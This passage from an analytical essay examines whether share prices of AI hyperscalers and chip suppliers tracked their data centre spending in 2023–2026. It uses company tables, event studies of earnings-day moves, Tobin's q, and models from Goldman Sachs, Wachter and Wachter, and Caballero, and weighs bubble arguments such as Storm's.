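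Results since then fit this account. Analysts now expect S&P 500 earnings to grow 33% in 2026, up from 15% at the start of the year, yet J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculates that the index had gained only 10.9% by November. The index's P/E had fallen 17.4%. William Blair's *Third Quarter 2026 Highlights* reports that Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in a year while its share price rose 22%.

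The two sides mostly agree on the facts. The profits are real in that customers paid for the equipment, and a falling P/E means investors are paying less for each dollar of profit. Neither fact shows that the profits will last. In November 2026 semiconductor shares traded at 12.7 times expected earnings, compared with 21.4 times for hyperscalers. At a required return of 10%, a ratio of 12.7 is fair if profits grow about 2% a year for ever. If profits instead stay level for three years and then halve for good, the shares are worth about 6.2 times next year's earnings, half the current price. The low ratio suggests that investors already expect growth to slow, but not a fall in profits of that size.

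Profit growth has also come to depend more on AI spending. Dividing Silverblatt's market values by his P/Es gives index earnings of about $1.79 trillion for 2023 and $2.25 trillion for 2025. Nvidia and Broadcom account for about $100 billion of the $456 billion increase, or 22%. Goldman Sachs' *The S&P 500 Is Forecast to Climb* (2026) attributes roughly half of 2026 earnings growth to companies that benefit from AI infrastructure. NeoFeed reports that the bank expected nearly 60% for the second quarter, with Nvidia and Micron alone supplying about 40%. Goldman counts more companies, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the 22%, but the difference is too large for that alone to explain. The earnings-bubble argument is therefore stronger for 2026 than for the 2024–2025 rise.

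The profits would be safer if the companies that use AI were also earning more from it, but so far there is little sign of this. In the second quarter of 2026, only 2% of S&P 500 companies quantified AI's effect on their earnings, according to *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?*. There was no statistically significant difference in earnings growth between companies that measured productivity gains from AI and the rest.

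Meanwhile, companies are having to charge past spending against their profits. The five largest plan to spend about $800 billion in 2026. If 65% of that goes on equipment that lasts six years and the rest on buildings that last 25, it will add about $100 billion a year to their depreciation. That is a quarter of what the four largest earned in 2025, and they must deduct it from profit even if they stop building.

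## Whether share prices rise when companies spend more on AI

J.P. Morgan strategist Vinny Amaru thought that AI construction drove both economic growth and share prices in the first half of 2025, and he had good evidence on growth. In Chase's *Are the strong returns of the S&P 500 a reflection* (2025), he notes that growth slowed from 2.5% in 2024 to an annual rate of 1.4%, and that investment in information processing equipment and software added more to it than consumer spending did.

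His evidence on share prices is thinner, consisting of analysts' profit forecasts, which had risen most for utilities and financial companies. Utilities sell power to data centres, but he credits deregulation and deal-making for much of the improvement at financial companies, and forecasts for technology companies were mixed. The quarterly figures fit his view even less well. Equipment and software added 1.3 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025, when the S&P 500 fell 4.6%, and 0.7 points in the second, when the index rose 10.6%. In both quarters, tariff news probably moved the index more than AI spending did.

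The claim that share prices track AI spending can mean several things, and one can be true while the others are false.

| Test | What should happen if prices track spending | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Company test | Companies that spend more gain more | The largest gains go to companies that spend little, or heavy spenders do no better than similar companies |
| Timing test | Prices rise in the years when spending rises | Prices jump while spending is flat, or slow down as spending speeds up |
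| News test | A company's shares rise when it announces more spending | Shares fall on such news, or the reaction depends on something else |

### Spending and returns by company

The next table covers the five largest spenders, three suppliers and Apple. Spending is cash paid for property and equipment in 2024 and 2025, by calendar year where possible. Share prices and market values changed by slightly different amounts because companies issue and buy back shares.

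| | Spending ($ billion) | Spending as share of end-2023 market value | Share price, two years | Gain in market value ($ billion) | Gain per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 215 | 14% | +52% | 900 | $4 |
| Alphabet | 144 | 8% | +124% | 2,030 | $14 |
| Microsoft | 139 | 5% | +29% | 800 | $6 |
| Meta | 111 | 12% | +86% | 750 | $7 |
| Oracle | 45 | 16% | +85% | 270 | $6 |
| Nvidia | 9 | 0.7% | +277% | 3,310 | about $370 |
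| Broadcom | 1 | 0.2% | +210% | 1,120 | about $1,000 |
| Micron | 24 | 26% | +234% | 230 | $9 |
| Apple | 22 | 0.7% | +41% | 1,000 | about $45 |

The five hyperscalers accounted for about 98% of the combined capital spending by these companies and the two chip designers, Nvidia and Broadcom, but only about half of the gain in market value. Nvidia and Broadcom spend little because other companies make their chips. Across the whole list, higher spending did not go with larger share price gains, and the largest percentage gains went to companies that received the hyperscalers' money.

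Gain per dollar spent does not measure the return on the spending. Apple scores well mainly because it spent so little, and Alphabet's gain had causes besides data centres. Its shares rose 9% on 3 September 2025, for example, after a judge declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Micron, a supplier, also spends heavily, but on its own memory factories rather than on data centres. Its shares more than tripled, and investors wanted them mainly because of demand from data centre owners.

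Comparing the hyperscalers with one another is fairer. Amazon spent the most but gained less than Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Across the five companies, the correlation between dollars spent and share price gains is about −0.3, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means no relationship. It is about +0.2 if spending is measured relative to each company's starting value. Neither figure means much with only five companies.

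Growth in spending matches share price gains better. From 2023 to 2025, Alphabet's spending grew 2.8-fold, Meta's 2.6-fold, Amazon's 2.5-fold and Microsoft's 2.4-fold, and their share price gains ranked in the same order. With four companies, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. The differences in spending growth are also much smaller than the differences in returns, and Oracle doesn't fit the pattern. Its spending roughly tripled in 2025 alone, but its shares did no better than Meta's over the two years. Even a solid pattern would not show that spending raised share prices, because a company whose cloud service is selling well has reason to build more and also becomes more valuable.

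### Spending sped up as returns slowed

The timing test gives a clearer result. The table compares growth in the five companies' spending with the average share price return of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The 2026 spending figure covers only those four companies and is based on their October guidance.

| Year | Growth in spending | Average return of the four | S&P 500 price return |
|---|---|---|---|
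| 2023 | −3% | +98% | +24% |
| 2024 | +51% | +39% | +23% |
| 2025 | +69% | +25% | +16% |
| 2026 | about +80% | – | +8% by 1 December |

The four companies' shares nearly doubled in the year when spending was flat, and rose more slowly each year as spending sped up. By late July 2026, Microsoft was down 21% for the year, Meta was down 9.8% and Amazon was roughly level (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026, *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*). Apple, which mostly pays other companies for AI models instead of building its own data centres, was up 23%.

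These figures could still fit the idea that prices track spending. Part of the 2023 gain was a recovery from the fall in 2022, and investors may also have anticipated the spending of 2024 to 2026. Anticipation is plausible, but allowing for it makes the idea hard to disprove, because with four yearly figures an analyst can nearly always find some delay that makes the two series match.

Evidence on optimism supports the idea that expectations came first. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, a study for the San Francisco Fed, measured how US listed companies talked about AI in their quarterly calls with investors:

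AI sentiment = (positive words − negative words in sentences about AI) ÷ all sentences in the call

If a call has 400 sentences, and those about AI contain 12 positive words and 4 negative ones, the score is (12 − 4) ÷ 400 = 0.02. The economists counted a company as "AI positive" in a quarter if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average since 2012. The proportion of AI-positive companies rose from near zero in 2016 to almost 25% in the third quarter of 2025.

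In 2023 the AI-positive companies increased their investment more slowly than other companies, but in the first three quarters of 2025 their investment grew about 25 percentage points faster. They accounted for all the growth in listed companies' capital spending since the start of 2024, while the other companies' spending shrank slightly. Nearly all of the increase came from the very largest AI-positive companies, mostly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. These largest companies contributed 10 of the 11 percentage points that AI-positive companies added to investment growth in 2025.

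Kalyani and Li found that optimism about AI spread to a quarter of listed companies, while the extra spending was confined to about four companies. They did not look at share prices, but if investors shared that optimism, they could have bid up hundreds of companies that built nothing. Their results can't show whether optimism caused the spending, because executives who have already decided to spend billions on AI have good reason to speak well of it.

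### How an event study works

The news test needs a way to separate a company's own news from everything else that moved the market that day. Economists use an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return they would have expected without the news:

abnormal return = actual return − β × return of the index

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. A share with a beta of 2 typically falls 2% when the index falls 1%.

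In January 2025 the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and said it had taken far less computing to train. Investors concluded that hyperscalers might need fewer chips. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which erased about $589 billion of market value, and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Nvidia's beta was about 2, so its expected return that day was −3% and its abnormal return was about −14%.

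A very large company can distort its own abnormal return by moving the index it is measured against. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October 2026, the day after its quarterly results, while the S&P 500 fell 0.3%. Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reports that four out of five companies in the index rose that day. Alphabet lost about $500 billion, the second-largest one-day loss of market value on record, according to Morningstar's *Tech Down as Alphabet Slides* (2026). That is about 0.75% of the index's value, so the rest of the index must have risen by nearly 0.5%. Measured against those other companies, Alphabet's abnormal return was about −13%.

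The DeepSeek case is unusually easy to interpret because Nvidia published no news of its own that day. Hyperscalers almost always announce spending plans together with their quarterly earnings, so an event study cannot separate the effects of the two on the share price.

The measured effect also depends on the time window. Euronews published *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) before the US market opened on 22 October 2026, but Meta closed down 7%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings*. A week later, Amazon fell about 7% in evening trading after its results, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). It was down 4.4% the next morning and 1.4% at the close, slightly better than the S&P 500, which fell 1.8% that day. A study that used only the evening price would have found a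 large loss.

### Price reactions, January 2025 to October 2026

The table lists the main cases. An asterisk marks a move in after-hours trading, which is less reliable than a closing price.

| Date | Company | News about spending | Share price | Other news at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia | DeepSeek suggests AI needs fewer chips | −17% | None |
| 10 September 2025 | Oracle | Plan raised from about $25 billion to $35 billion | +36% | Signed contracts more than triple to $455 billion |
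| 30 October 2025 | Alphabet | Plan for 2025 raised to $91–93 billion | +2.5% | Cloud revenue up 34% |
| 30 October 2025 | Microsoft | Spending to grow faster than before | −2.9% | Azure, its cloud service, up 40% |
| 30 October 2025 | Meta | Much larger increase planned for 2026 | −11.3% | $16 billion tax charge |
| 6 February 2026 | Amazon | $200 billion planned for 2026 | −5.5% | Cloud revenue up 24%, less than rivals |
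| 29 April 2026 | Alphabet | Plan raised by $5 billion | almost +7%* | Cloud revenue up 63% |
| 29 April 2026 | Microsoft | $190 billion planned for 2026 | about 0%* | Azure up 40% |
| 29 April 2026 | Meta | Plan raised by $10 billion | over −6%* | No clear answer on when spending will pay off |
| 23 July 2026 | Alphabet | Plan raised to as much as $205 billion | over −7% | Cloud revenue up 82%; first negative free cash flow |
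| 29 July 2026 | Microsoft | Plans unchanged | nearly +9%* | Fastest cloud growth in four years |
| 29 July 2026 | Meta | Low end of plan raised | −7.5%* | Free cash flow down 91% |
| 22 October 2026 | Meta | Low end of plan raised | −7% | Earnings below forecasts; negative free cash flow |
| 29 October 2026 | Alphabet | Plan unchanged | −12.6% | Earnings and revenue below forecasts |
| 29 October 2026 | Microsoft | Plan cut by $5 billion | slightly down | Azure up 48% |
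| 30 October 2026 | Amazon | Plan unchanged | −1.4% | Earnings and revenue below forecasts |

Companies raised their spending plans in eleven of these cases. Their shares rose in three, fell in seven and barely moved in one. The count is only a rough guide, because journalists write more about large moves than small ones. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that investors reward spending in itself.

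The same news should move suppliers' and buyers' shares differently, because what hyperscalers spend is revenue for their suppliers. The reaction to DeepSeek fits this, since Broadcom fell 17% along with Nvidia, while Meta, which would have saved money if AI needed fewer chips, rose 1.9%. Investors were reacting to the prospect of lower spending, but the hyperscalers' spending sped up in 2025, and Nvidia's shares ended the year 39% higher.

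### Why the same news moved shares in opposite directions

Suppose a company worth $4 trillion announces an extra $20 billion of spending on data centres. Its value should rise by $10 billion if investors expect the data centres to bring in profits worth $30 billion today, and fall by $10 billion if they expect only $10 billion. Either way, the change is 0.25% of the company's value, far smaller than the moves in the table.

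The share-price moves were too large to reflect the extra spending alone. Amazon planned to spend about $70 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to 3% of its market value. Its shares fell 5.5%, more than they would have if investors had considered the whole increase wasted. In July 2026 Alphabet raised the top of its planned spending range by $15 billion, about 0.4% of its market value, and its shares fell over 7%. Investors must have changed their expectations of profits or spending over many years, and the new spending figures were one of several reasons.

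Until mid-2026, revenue explains most of the differences in how share prices reacted. Oracle's shares rose 36% in September 2025, more than the 25–30% Cembalest gives. Its earnings and revenue were slightly below forecasts, so only its new contracts can account for the rise. In December it raised its spending plan again, to about $50 billion, and its shares fell 11%. Revenue was weaker than analysts expected, and investors had begun to worry about Oracle's debt and its dependence on OpenAI.

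The October 2025 results fit the same pattern. Semafor's *Silicon Valley giants announce huge AI spending sprees* (2025) notes that Alphabet's shares rose while Microsoft's and Meta's fell, although all three announced similar spending increases. Alphabet sells computing to other companies and could point to faster cloud growth. Meta mostly uses its data centres for its apps, so outsiders find it harder to see what the spending earns. Amazon reported faster cloud growth a day later and raised its spending plan, and its shares rose 9.6%.

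In February 2026, analysts quoted in Bisnow's *Why Wall Street Is Punishing Amazon, But Not Google* (2026) gave the same explanation for Amazon's fall. The day before, Google had announced plans to spend up to $185 billion without a sell-off, and its cloud revenue had grown 48%, twice as fast as Amazon's. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, replied that a high growth rate is easier to achieve from a smaller base. Figures for the following quarter in *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026) support him. They imply that Amazon's cloud revenue grew by about $8.2 billion in a year and Google's by $7.7 billion, though Google's growth rate was more than twice as high.

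Gerut also shows that higher spending doesn't always mean more construction. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion (13%) of its $190 billion plan to higher component prices. That money buys no extra computing and goes to suppliers such as memory chip makers, so it should help their shares but not Microsoft's.

Alphabet's shares had their worst day in over a year in July, even though its cloud revenue had grown 82%, well above forecasts. Jason Lemire, an investment chief quoted by Wittenstein and Vlastelica, said of capital spending that "it used to be the more the better", and that investors now preferred less. Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2004, so it would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building. Its long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in the year to September, according to Kiplinger's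 *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Alphabet's Rare Double Miss*.

The same pressure affected the whole group. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined free cash flow of $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. A week after Alphabet's fall in July, Microsoft's shares rose in evening trading while Meta's fell. UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade* (2026) took the difference as a sign that investors still cared most about whether AI spending was bringing in revenue. Microsoft's lower spending figure that month came from its accounting change, so it is unlikely to explain the rise.

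### The results of October 2026

The October results are weak evidence about how AI spending affects share prices, even though headlines blamed spending for the falls. Alphabet left its 2026 spending plan unchanged and repeated that spending would rise significantly in 2027. But it earned $2.67 a share, against forecasts of $3.00, and its search revenue grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%. Ygal Arounian of the investment firm Wedbush thought the slowdown in search outweighed everything else in the results. Investors feared that AI answers, which show fewer advertisements, were starting to replace ordinary searches.

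This means spending may affect share prices indirectly. If search profits shrink, Alphabet has less cash to pay for its data centres, and the same plan becomes riskier. In *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026), the economist Christopher Low similarly argues that Amazon's weak retail sales meant it would need to borrow more to finance construction. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, says in the same article that the hyperscalers' spending was broadly in line with expectations. If he is right, the new information that month was about revenue rather than spending.

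Microsoft and Tesla both cut their capital spending plans, and their shares still fell. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, and Azure grew 48%. Its shares rose about 4% in evening trading but ended the next day slightly lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026). Tesla cut its spending forecast from $25 billion to $20 billion, and its shares fell 3.1% on a day when the index fell 1.2%. Both should have done better if investors had simply come to dislike capital spending.

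The hyperscalers' record spending didn't lift suppliers' shares either, nor did several companies' plans to spend even more in 2027. On 30 October, Nvidia fell 4.2%, AMD 10.9% and Intel 28.6%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls Another 747 Points as Intel Is Way Outside*. Intel fell mostly because personal computer makers were struggling with high memory prices, which the AI boom had caused. Daily Herald's *The sell-off for tech stocks worsens* (2026) links the other chip companies' falls to worries that high interest rates would slow data centre construction. Suppliers' shares therefore seem to follow the spending that investors expect several years ahead, which can fall while current spending breaks records.

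### Evidence from many companies at once

A few dozen news stories can't show how investors treat AI companies in general. The economists Nicola Borri, Yukun Liu and Aleh Tsyvinski took a broader approach, described in Yale University's *Analysis of 380 trillion AI tokens* (2026). They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, from January 2024 to April 2026. Their method has three steps:

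1. They calculated the weekly growth in AI use, measured in tokens, and called it the "AI factor".
2. They estimated each company's exposure, meaning how much its share price tends to rise in weeks when AI use grows quickly.
3. They compared the later returns of companies with high and low exposure.

Shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.64% a week more than shares in the least exposed, which compounds to 39% a year. The most exposed group included retailers, makers of consumer durables and manufacturers as well as technology companies. The link with returns was strongest for heavy, paid use of the most advanced models.

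The AI factor measures how much people use AI, not how much companies spend on data centres, so a retailer can be highly exposed without owning any AI chips. The result therefore fits the price reactions better than a simple link with spending would. Investors bid up shares on signs that customers were using AI, and on data centre investment when it seemed likely to serve those customers.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, and many of its customers are software developers, who may not be typical. The data cover only about 120 weeks, nearly all during a boom. The extra return could compensate investors for risk, because the same shares might fall furthest if AI use stopped growing. It could also reflect a run of good news that won't repeat.

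Older research suggests that heavy investment tends to be followed by lower share returns. Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008), in *Asset Growth and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, sorted US companies each year from 1968 to 2003 into ten groups by how fast their total assets had grown. After adjustment for risk, shares in the slowest-growing group later returned about 20 percentage points a year more than shares in the fastest-growing group.

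Titman, Wei and Xie (2004), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, compared companies' capital spending as a share of sales with their own averages over the previous three years, and found that the shares of companies with large increases did worse afterwards. Alphabet's spending on property and equipment rose from an average of 12% of sales in 2022–2024 to about 23% in 2025, a very large increase by this measure. The effect was stronger among companies with plenty of cash and little debt, which the researchers took as a sign that managers with money to spare build too much. That describes the hyperscalers fairly well in 2024 but less well in 2026, now that several of them borrow to build and lenders have more influence.

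Shares can earn low returns after heavy company spending even if managers didn't waste the money. When investors accept a lower return, share prices rise and more projects become worth building, so companies invest more. Their shares then earn the lower return investors accepted. On this account, high prices lead to high spending, rather than the other way round.

The main objection to applying this research to the hyperscalers is their size. Fama and French (2008), in *Dissecting Anomalies*, found the asset-growth effect among small companies but not among large ones. Cooper and colleagues had reported that it held for large companies too, but most of the companies they classed as large were a tiny fraction of Amazon's size. The studies also average over thousands of companies in many industries and decades, whereas the five hyperscalers are making the same bet at the same time and so are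 closer to a single observation.

The hyperscalers' record so far is mixed. Alphabet increased its spending faster than Amazon, Microsoft or Meta from 2023 to 2025 and had the best return of the four, contrary to what the older research would predict. The weak returns of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the first seven months of 2026, when the S&P 500 gained 8.3%, are consistent with that research, but the studies measured returns over at least a year.

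## Whether market value is in line with the capital built and the profits expected

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent about $757 billion on property and equipment from 2023 to 2025. According to Goldman Sachs, AI-related companies gained about $19 trillion in market value between November 2022 and December 2025. That is about $25 for every dollar the five companies spent. By July 2026 the gain had reached $27 trillion and the five had spent roughly $1.1 trillion, so the ratio was still about 25.

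That ratio compares the gains of one group of companies with the spending of another. The $27 trillion includes Nvidia and other suppliers, which received much of the money instead of spending it. A fairer comparison would use the same companies for both figures.

### Tobin's q

The economist James Tobin compared a company's market value with the cost of its capital:

q = market value ÷ cost of replacing the company's capital

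When q is 1, investors value the company at what it would cost to rebuild it. When q is above 1, new capital may add more to market value than it costs, which gives the company a reason to invest.

Company accounts don't give replacement costs, but a method from Wachter and Wachter allows a rough estimate. They assume that in 2022 the five companies spent only enough to replace worn-out equipment, and that a quarter of their capital wears out each year. Spending of $155 billion that year then implies capital of $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. The table adds each later year's spending and subtracts wear. It also shows the result if only an eighth wears out each year, since buildings last much longer than servers.

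| Five companies | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | $7.3 trillion | $12.1 trillion | +65% |
| Capital, a quarter wearing out each year | $0.62 trillion | $0.90 trillion | +46% |
| q | 12 | 13 | |
| Capital, an eighth wearing out each year | $1.24 trillion | $1.52 trillion | +23% |
| q | 6 | 8 | |

On either assumption, q was already far above 1 before spending surged, and it increased only moderately during the 2024–2025 market rise. Most of the gap between these companies' market value and their capital therefore existed before the data centre boom.

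A hypothetical cloud company shows how q can be this high without mispricing. It owns $100 billion of servers and buildings, and its investors require a return of 10% a year.

| What the company has | Yearly profit | Market value | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and buildings that earn a normal return | $10 billion | $100 billion | 1 |
| Also software and research that cost $100 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion | 2 |
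| Also few competitors, so it can charge more | $30 billion | $300 billion | 3 |
| Also profit that grows 4% a year, after paying for the growth | $30 billion | $500 billion | 5 |

The software and research are intangible capital. Accountants mostly treat spending on them as a yearly cost, so it is left out of the denominator of q. This is why q is not very informative about Nvidia, whose most valuable assets are chip designs and software.

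The last row would look the same if investors were wrong about the 4% growth, so a high q doesn't show whether a business is well protected or overrated.

A company's q also doesn't show whether its next data centre is worth building. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has $100 billion of capital, so its q is 10, and is considering a $10 billion data centre that would bring in future profits worth $11 billion today. The q of that project, which economists call marginal q, is only 1.1. Share price reactions to spending plans suggest that investors put marginal q close to 1. Shares fell in seven of the eleven cases where companies raised their plans, but they would have risen in almost every case if investors had thought each extra dollar of spending was worth ten. This is weak evidence, because other news also affected most of those reactions.

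### The $9 trillion test

Goldman's Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang compared the market gain with expected profits. They estimated how much AI would raise productivity, how much of the benefit would go to the owners of US companies, and what those future profits are worth today. Their baseline estimate is about $9 trillion, a third of the $27 trillion gain. It would have been nearly half of the $19 trillion gain as of December 2025.

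Wilson and Chang point out that AI did not cause all of the gain, because the hyperscalers have large businesses outside it. Some of the gain also reflects the wider market's rise. The 42 companies on J.P. Morgan's list rose 190% from November 2022 to December 2025, while the rest of the S&P 500 rose 26%. If Goldman's companies also rose 190%, they started at about $10 trillion, and a 26% rise would account for only $2.6 trillion of their $19 trillion gain.

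More optimistic assumptions about AI can close the rest of the gap. Wilson and Chang list the size of the productivity gain, the speed of adoption and the share of the gain that goes to companies as the assumptions that matter. The table shows the effect of changing each one, using illustrative figures that are not Goldman's. In the first row, AI adds $3.1 trillion a year to US output (10% of today's GDP) starting in ten years, and companies' owners keep 30% of it as profit. That profit then grows 3% a year, and investors require a return of 8%.

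| Assumptions | Value today |
|---|---|
| Starting case | $8.6 trillion |
| AI adds 15% to output instead of 10% | $12.9 trillion |
| Owners keep 45% instead of 30% | $12.9 trillion |
| The gains arrive in five years instead of ten | $12.7 trillion |
| Any two of these changes | about $19 trillion |
| All three | $28.5 trillion |

No single change comes close to $27 trillion. If a third of the gain has nothing to do with AI, two changes are enough.

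Wilson and Chang think the most credible route is for AI companies to earn a larger share of profits than the baseline allows. They could do this by keeping more of the new output or by taking profits from other companies. If investors expected AI companies to take profits from others, shares outside AI should have fallen, but the rest of the S&P 500 also rose. Investors therefore seem to expect larger profits overall, which is harder to achieve than shifting profits between companies.

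The gap could also exist because the $9 trillion is too low. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, define a bubble as the part of a price that exceeds the value of expected profits. They warn that any test for a bubble also tests the analyst's model, so an excess may mean only that the model misses a source of profit.

Market values also move much faster than estimates of this kind. The companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion on 5 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Democrats had won widely in the US elections, and investors feared tougher rules for AI and data centres. That loss was more than a quarter of all the AI profit in Goldman's baseline. The S&P 500 closed at 7,291.60 on 4 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care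 leads the rally* (2026). That is slightly below its level at the end of July, so the July comparison probably still roughly holds.

### What the spending implies about productivity

Goldman's economists start from AI's likely effect on the economy. Jessica Wachter of the Wharton business school and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72 work backwards. They ask how productive AI must have become for the hyperscalers' spending to break even:

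1. A company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar spent earns just enough to cover the return investors require and the wear on the equipment. Wachter and Wachter put these at 15% and 25% a year, so the last dollar must earn 40 cents a year.
2. Each extra server earns less than the one before. If AI becomes twice as productive, companies can own twice as much equipment before the last dollar's earnings fall back to 40 cents. The capital they want therefore grows in proportion to productivity.
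3. The five companies had $620 billion of capital before the boom. If productivity then rose *m* times, they want 620 × *m*.
4. From 2024 to 2027 they must replace a year's wear on the old capital, add the new capital, and replace three years' wear on the larger total. In billions of dollars, this costs 620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75 × *m*).
5. The companies' actual and expected spending over those four years is $2,452 billion, which gives *m* ≈ 2.7.

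The productivity of the AI sector must therefore have risen about 2.7 times. Of the $2,452 billion, $1,090 billion is Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027, since no company has published a plan for that year. The result is not very sensitive to this estimate. If 2027 spending only matched their 2026 figure of $755 billion, *m* would be 2.4 instead of 2.7.

The life of the equipment matters more:

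| Average life of the capital | Productivity must rise |
|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 3.1 times |
| 4 years, as Wachter and Wachter assume | 2.7 times |
| 8 years | 2.1 times |

In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter add that the formula treats companies as if they expanded all at once in 2024. Most of the spending comes later, so less of it goes to replacing worn-out equipment and more to expansion. Allowing for this raises the figure to between 3.4 and 5.0.

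To get from productivity to GDP, they also assume that AI has a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 points | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20 points | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58 points | 39% |

Only the first row comes from the spending data. The other two depend on the 50% figure, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. Even 5 points is far above the roughly 0.7 points that the economist Daron Acemoglu, after studying which work tasks AI can do, expected it to add to productivity over ten years.

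The method reveals managers' beliefs, which may be mistaken. Wachter and Wachter cite the fibre-optic networks that telecommunications companies built in the late 1990s for demand that did not come in time. If AI's gains fail to appear, they write, the investment in AI will be "the largest capital misallocation in history".

Companies may also build too much because each hopes to win the whole market. Wachter and Wachter test this by assuming that each company expects to be the only survivor. Each would still need a large jump in productivity, from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so the race alone doesn't explain the spending. In such a race, though, some of the losers' equipment would go to waste, and GDP would gain less.

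The calculation is weakest where spending is defensive. Suppose a search company would lose profits worth $300 billion to AI rivals if it did nothing, and can prevent this by spending $200 billion on data centres. The spending is worthwhile for shareholders, but it only keeps profits at their previous level. An economist who assumed that the data centres must bring in new profits would infer a large jump in productivity that never happened. Investors' worries about Alphabet's search business in October 2026 suggest that some of its spending is defensive.

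The estimate could instead be too low if cautious managers build less than would be profitable, or if companies with little competition hold back capacity to keep prices high.

### Optimism that pays for lasting capital

The MIT economist Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* that investors' optimism can change AI's value, which the discussion so far has treated as independent of their beliefs. High share prices lead companies to build more, and the economy then has more capital even if prices later fall.

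He makes the growth of capital depend on q:

yearly growth of capital = ψ × log(q) − δ

Here δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, log is the natural logarithm, and ψ measures how strongly companies respond to market prices. With the illustrative values δ = 10% and ψ = 0.36, capital stays constant when q is 1.32, grows 15% a year when q is 2 and shrinks 10% a year when q is 1.

AI capital does work that people used to do, so as it accumulates, more of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital. Caballero assumes that owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Their savings eventually push down interest rates, which makes a large capital stock cheaper to hold. The economy can therefore settle with either little AI capital or a lot.

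If investors price shares correctly, an economy that starts in the low state stays there. It needs a period of excessive optimism to reach the high one. Suppose capital starts at 100 and the high state can sustain itself only once capital passes 160. Optimism lifts q to 2:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 115 | 132 | 152 | 175 |

If investors become disappointed in year 3, q drops, companies stop replacing their equipment, and capital shrinks back to 100. If they become disappointed in year 4, share prices still fall, but the capital stays. Caballero writes that temporary overvaluation "can leave a permanent real legacy".

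Workers earn higher wages in the high state, although their share of total income is lower, while the investors who paid for the construction bear the fall in share prices. Interest rates rise during the boom, which fits the increase in 2026, and fall only once the economy reaches the high state.

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, was more pessimistic about the boom. In it, Caballero warned that a loss of confidence could set off a self-fulfilling crash. In the July version, prices fall because investors gradually learn that returns are lower than they hoped.

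Caballero doesn't estimate where the threshold lies or how close the US is to it. AI equipment also wears out quickly, which makes it harder for the investment to leave a lasting legacy. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, less than a quarter is left after five years unless companies keep replacing it. Buildings and power connections last longer, but they make up only about a third of a data centre's cost.

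In his model, q returns to the same normal level in both states, so prices above that level never last. But the overpricing may pay for the capital, so shares can be too expensive in 2026 even if the data centres turn out to be worth building.

### The sceptics, and the customers who pay

The economist Servaas Storm is confident that the data centres won't pay off. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025), he gave four reasons for predicting that the investment bubble would burst. The table compares these reasons with what has happened in the year since.

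| Storm's argument, December 2025 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customers will not pay enough to justify $5 trillion of spending from 2026 to 2030 | Cloud revenue has grown faster and faster |
| AI companies will have to borrow heavily against chips that become obsolete in two or three years | Borrowing has risen sharply; how long chips stay useful is still in dispute |
| Shortages of workers, equipment and grid connections will delay construction, perhaps from two years to seven or more | Delays are real, but spending has still roughly doubled |
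| Building ever larger models has stopped producing much improvement | Models have improved a great deal |

His last argument has held up worst, his point about borrowing has held up best, and the one about construction is partly right. Microsoft cut its spending plan in October because outside companies were late in delivering capacity, and the Straits Times lists data centre delays and local opposition among investors' worries in November. Delays hurt suppliers waiting to sell equipment, but they also keep computing scarce, which helps owners of existing data centres.

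Storm also cites the Shiller price-earnings ratio, which divides share prices by average earnings over the previous ten years, after inflation. The S&P 500's ratio passed 40 in November 2025, close to its record of 44 in December 1999. It has exceeded 30 only six times since 1871, and the five earlier episodes all ended in falls of between 20% and 89%.

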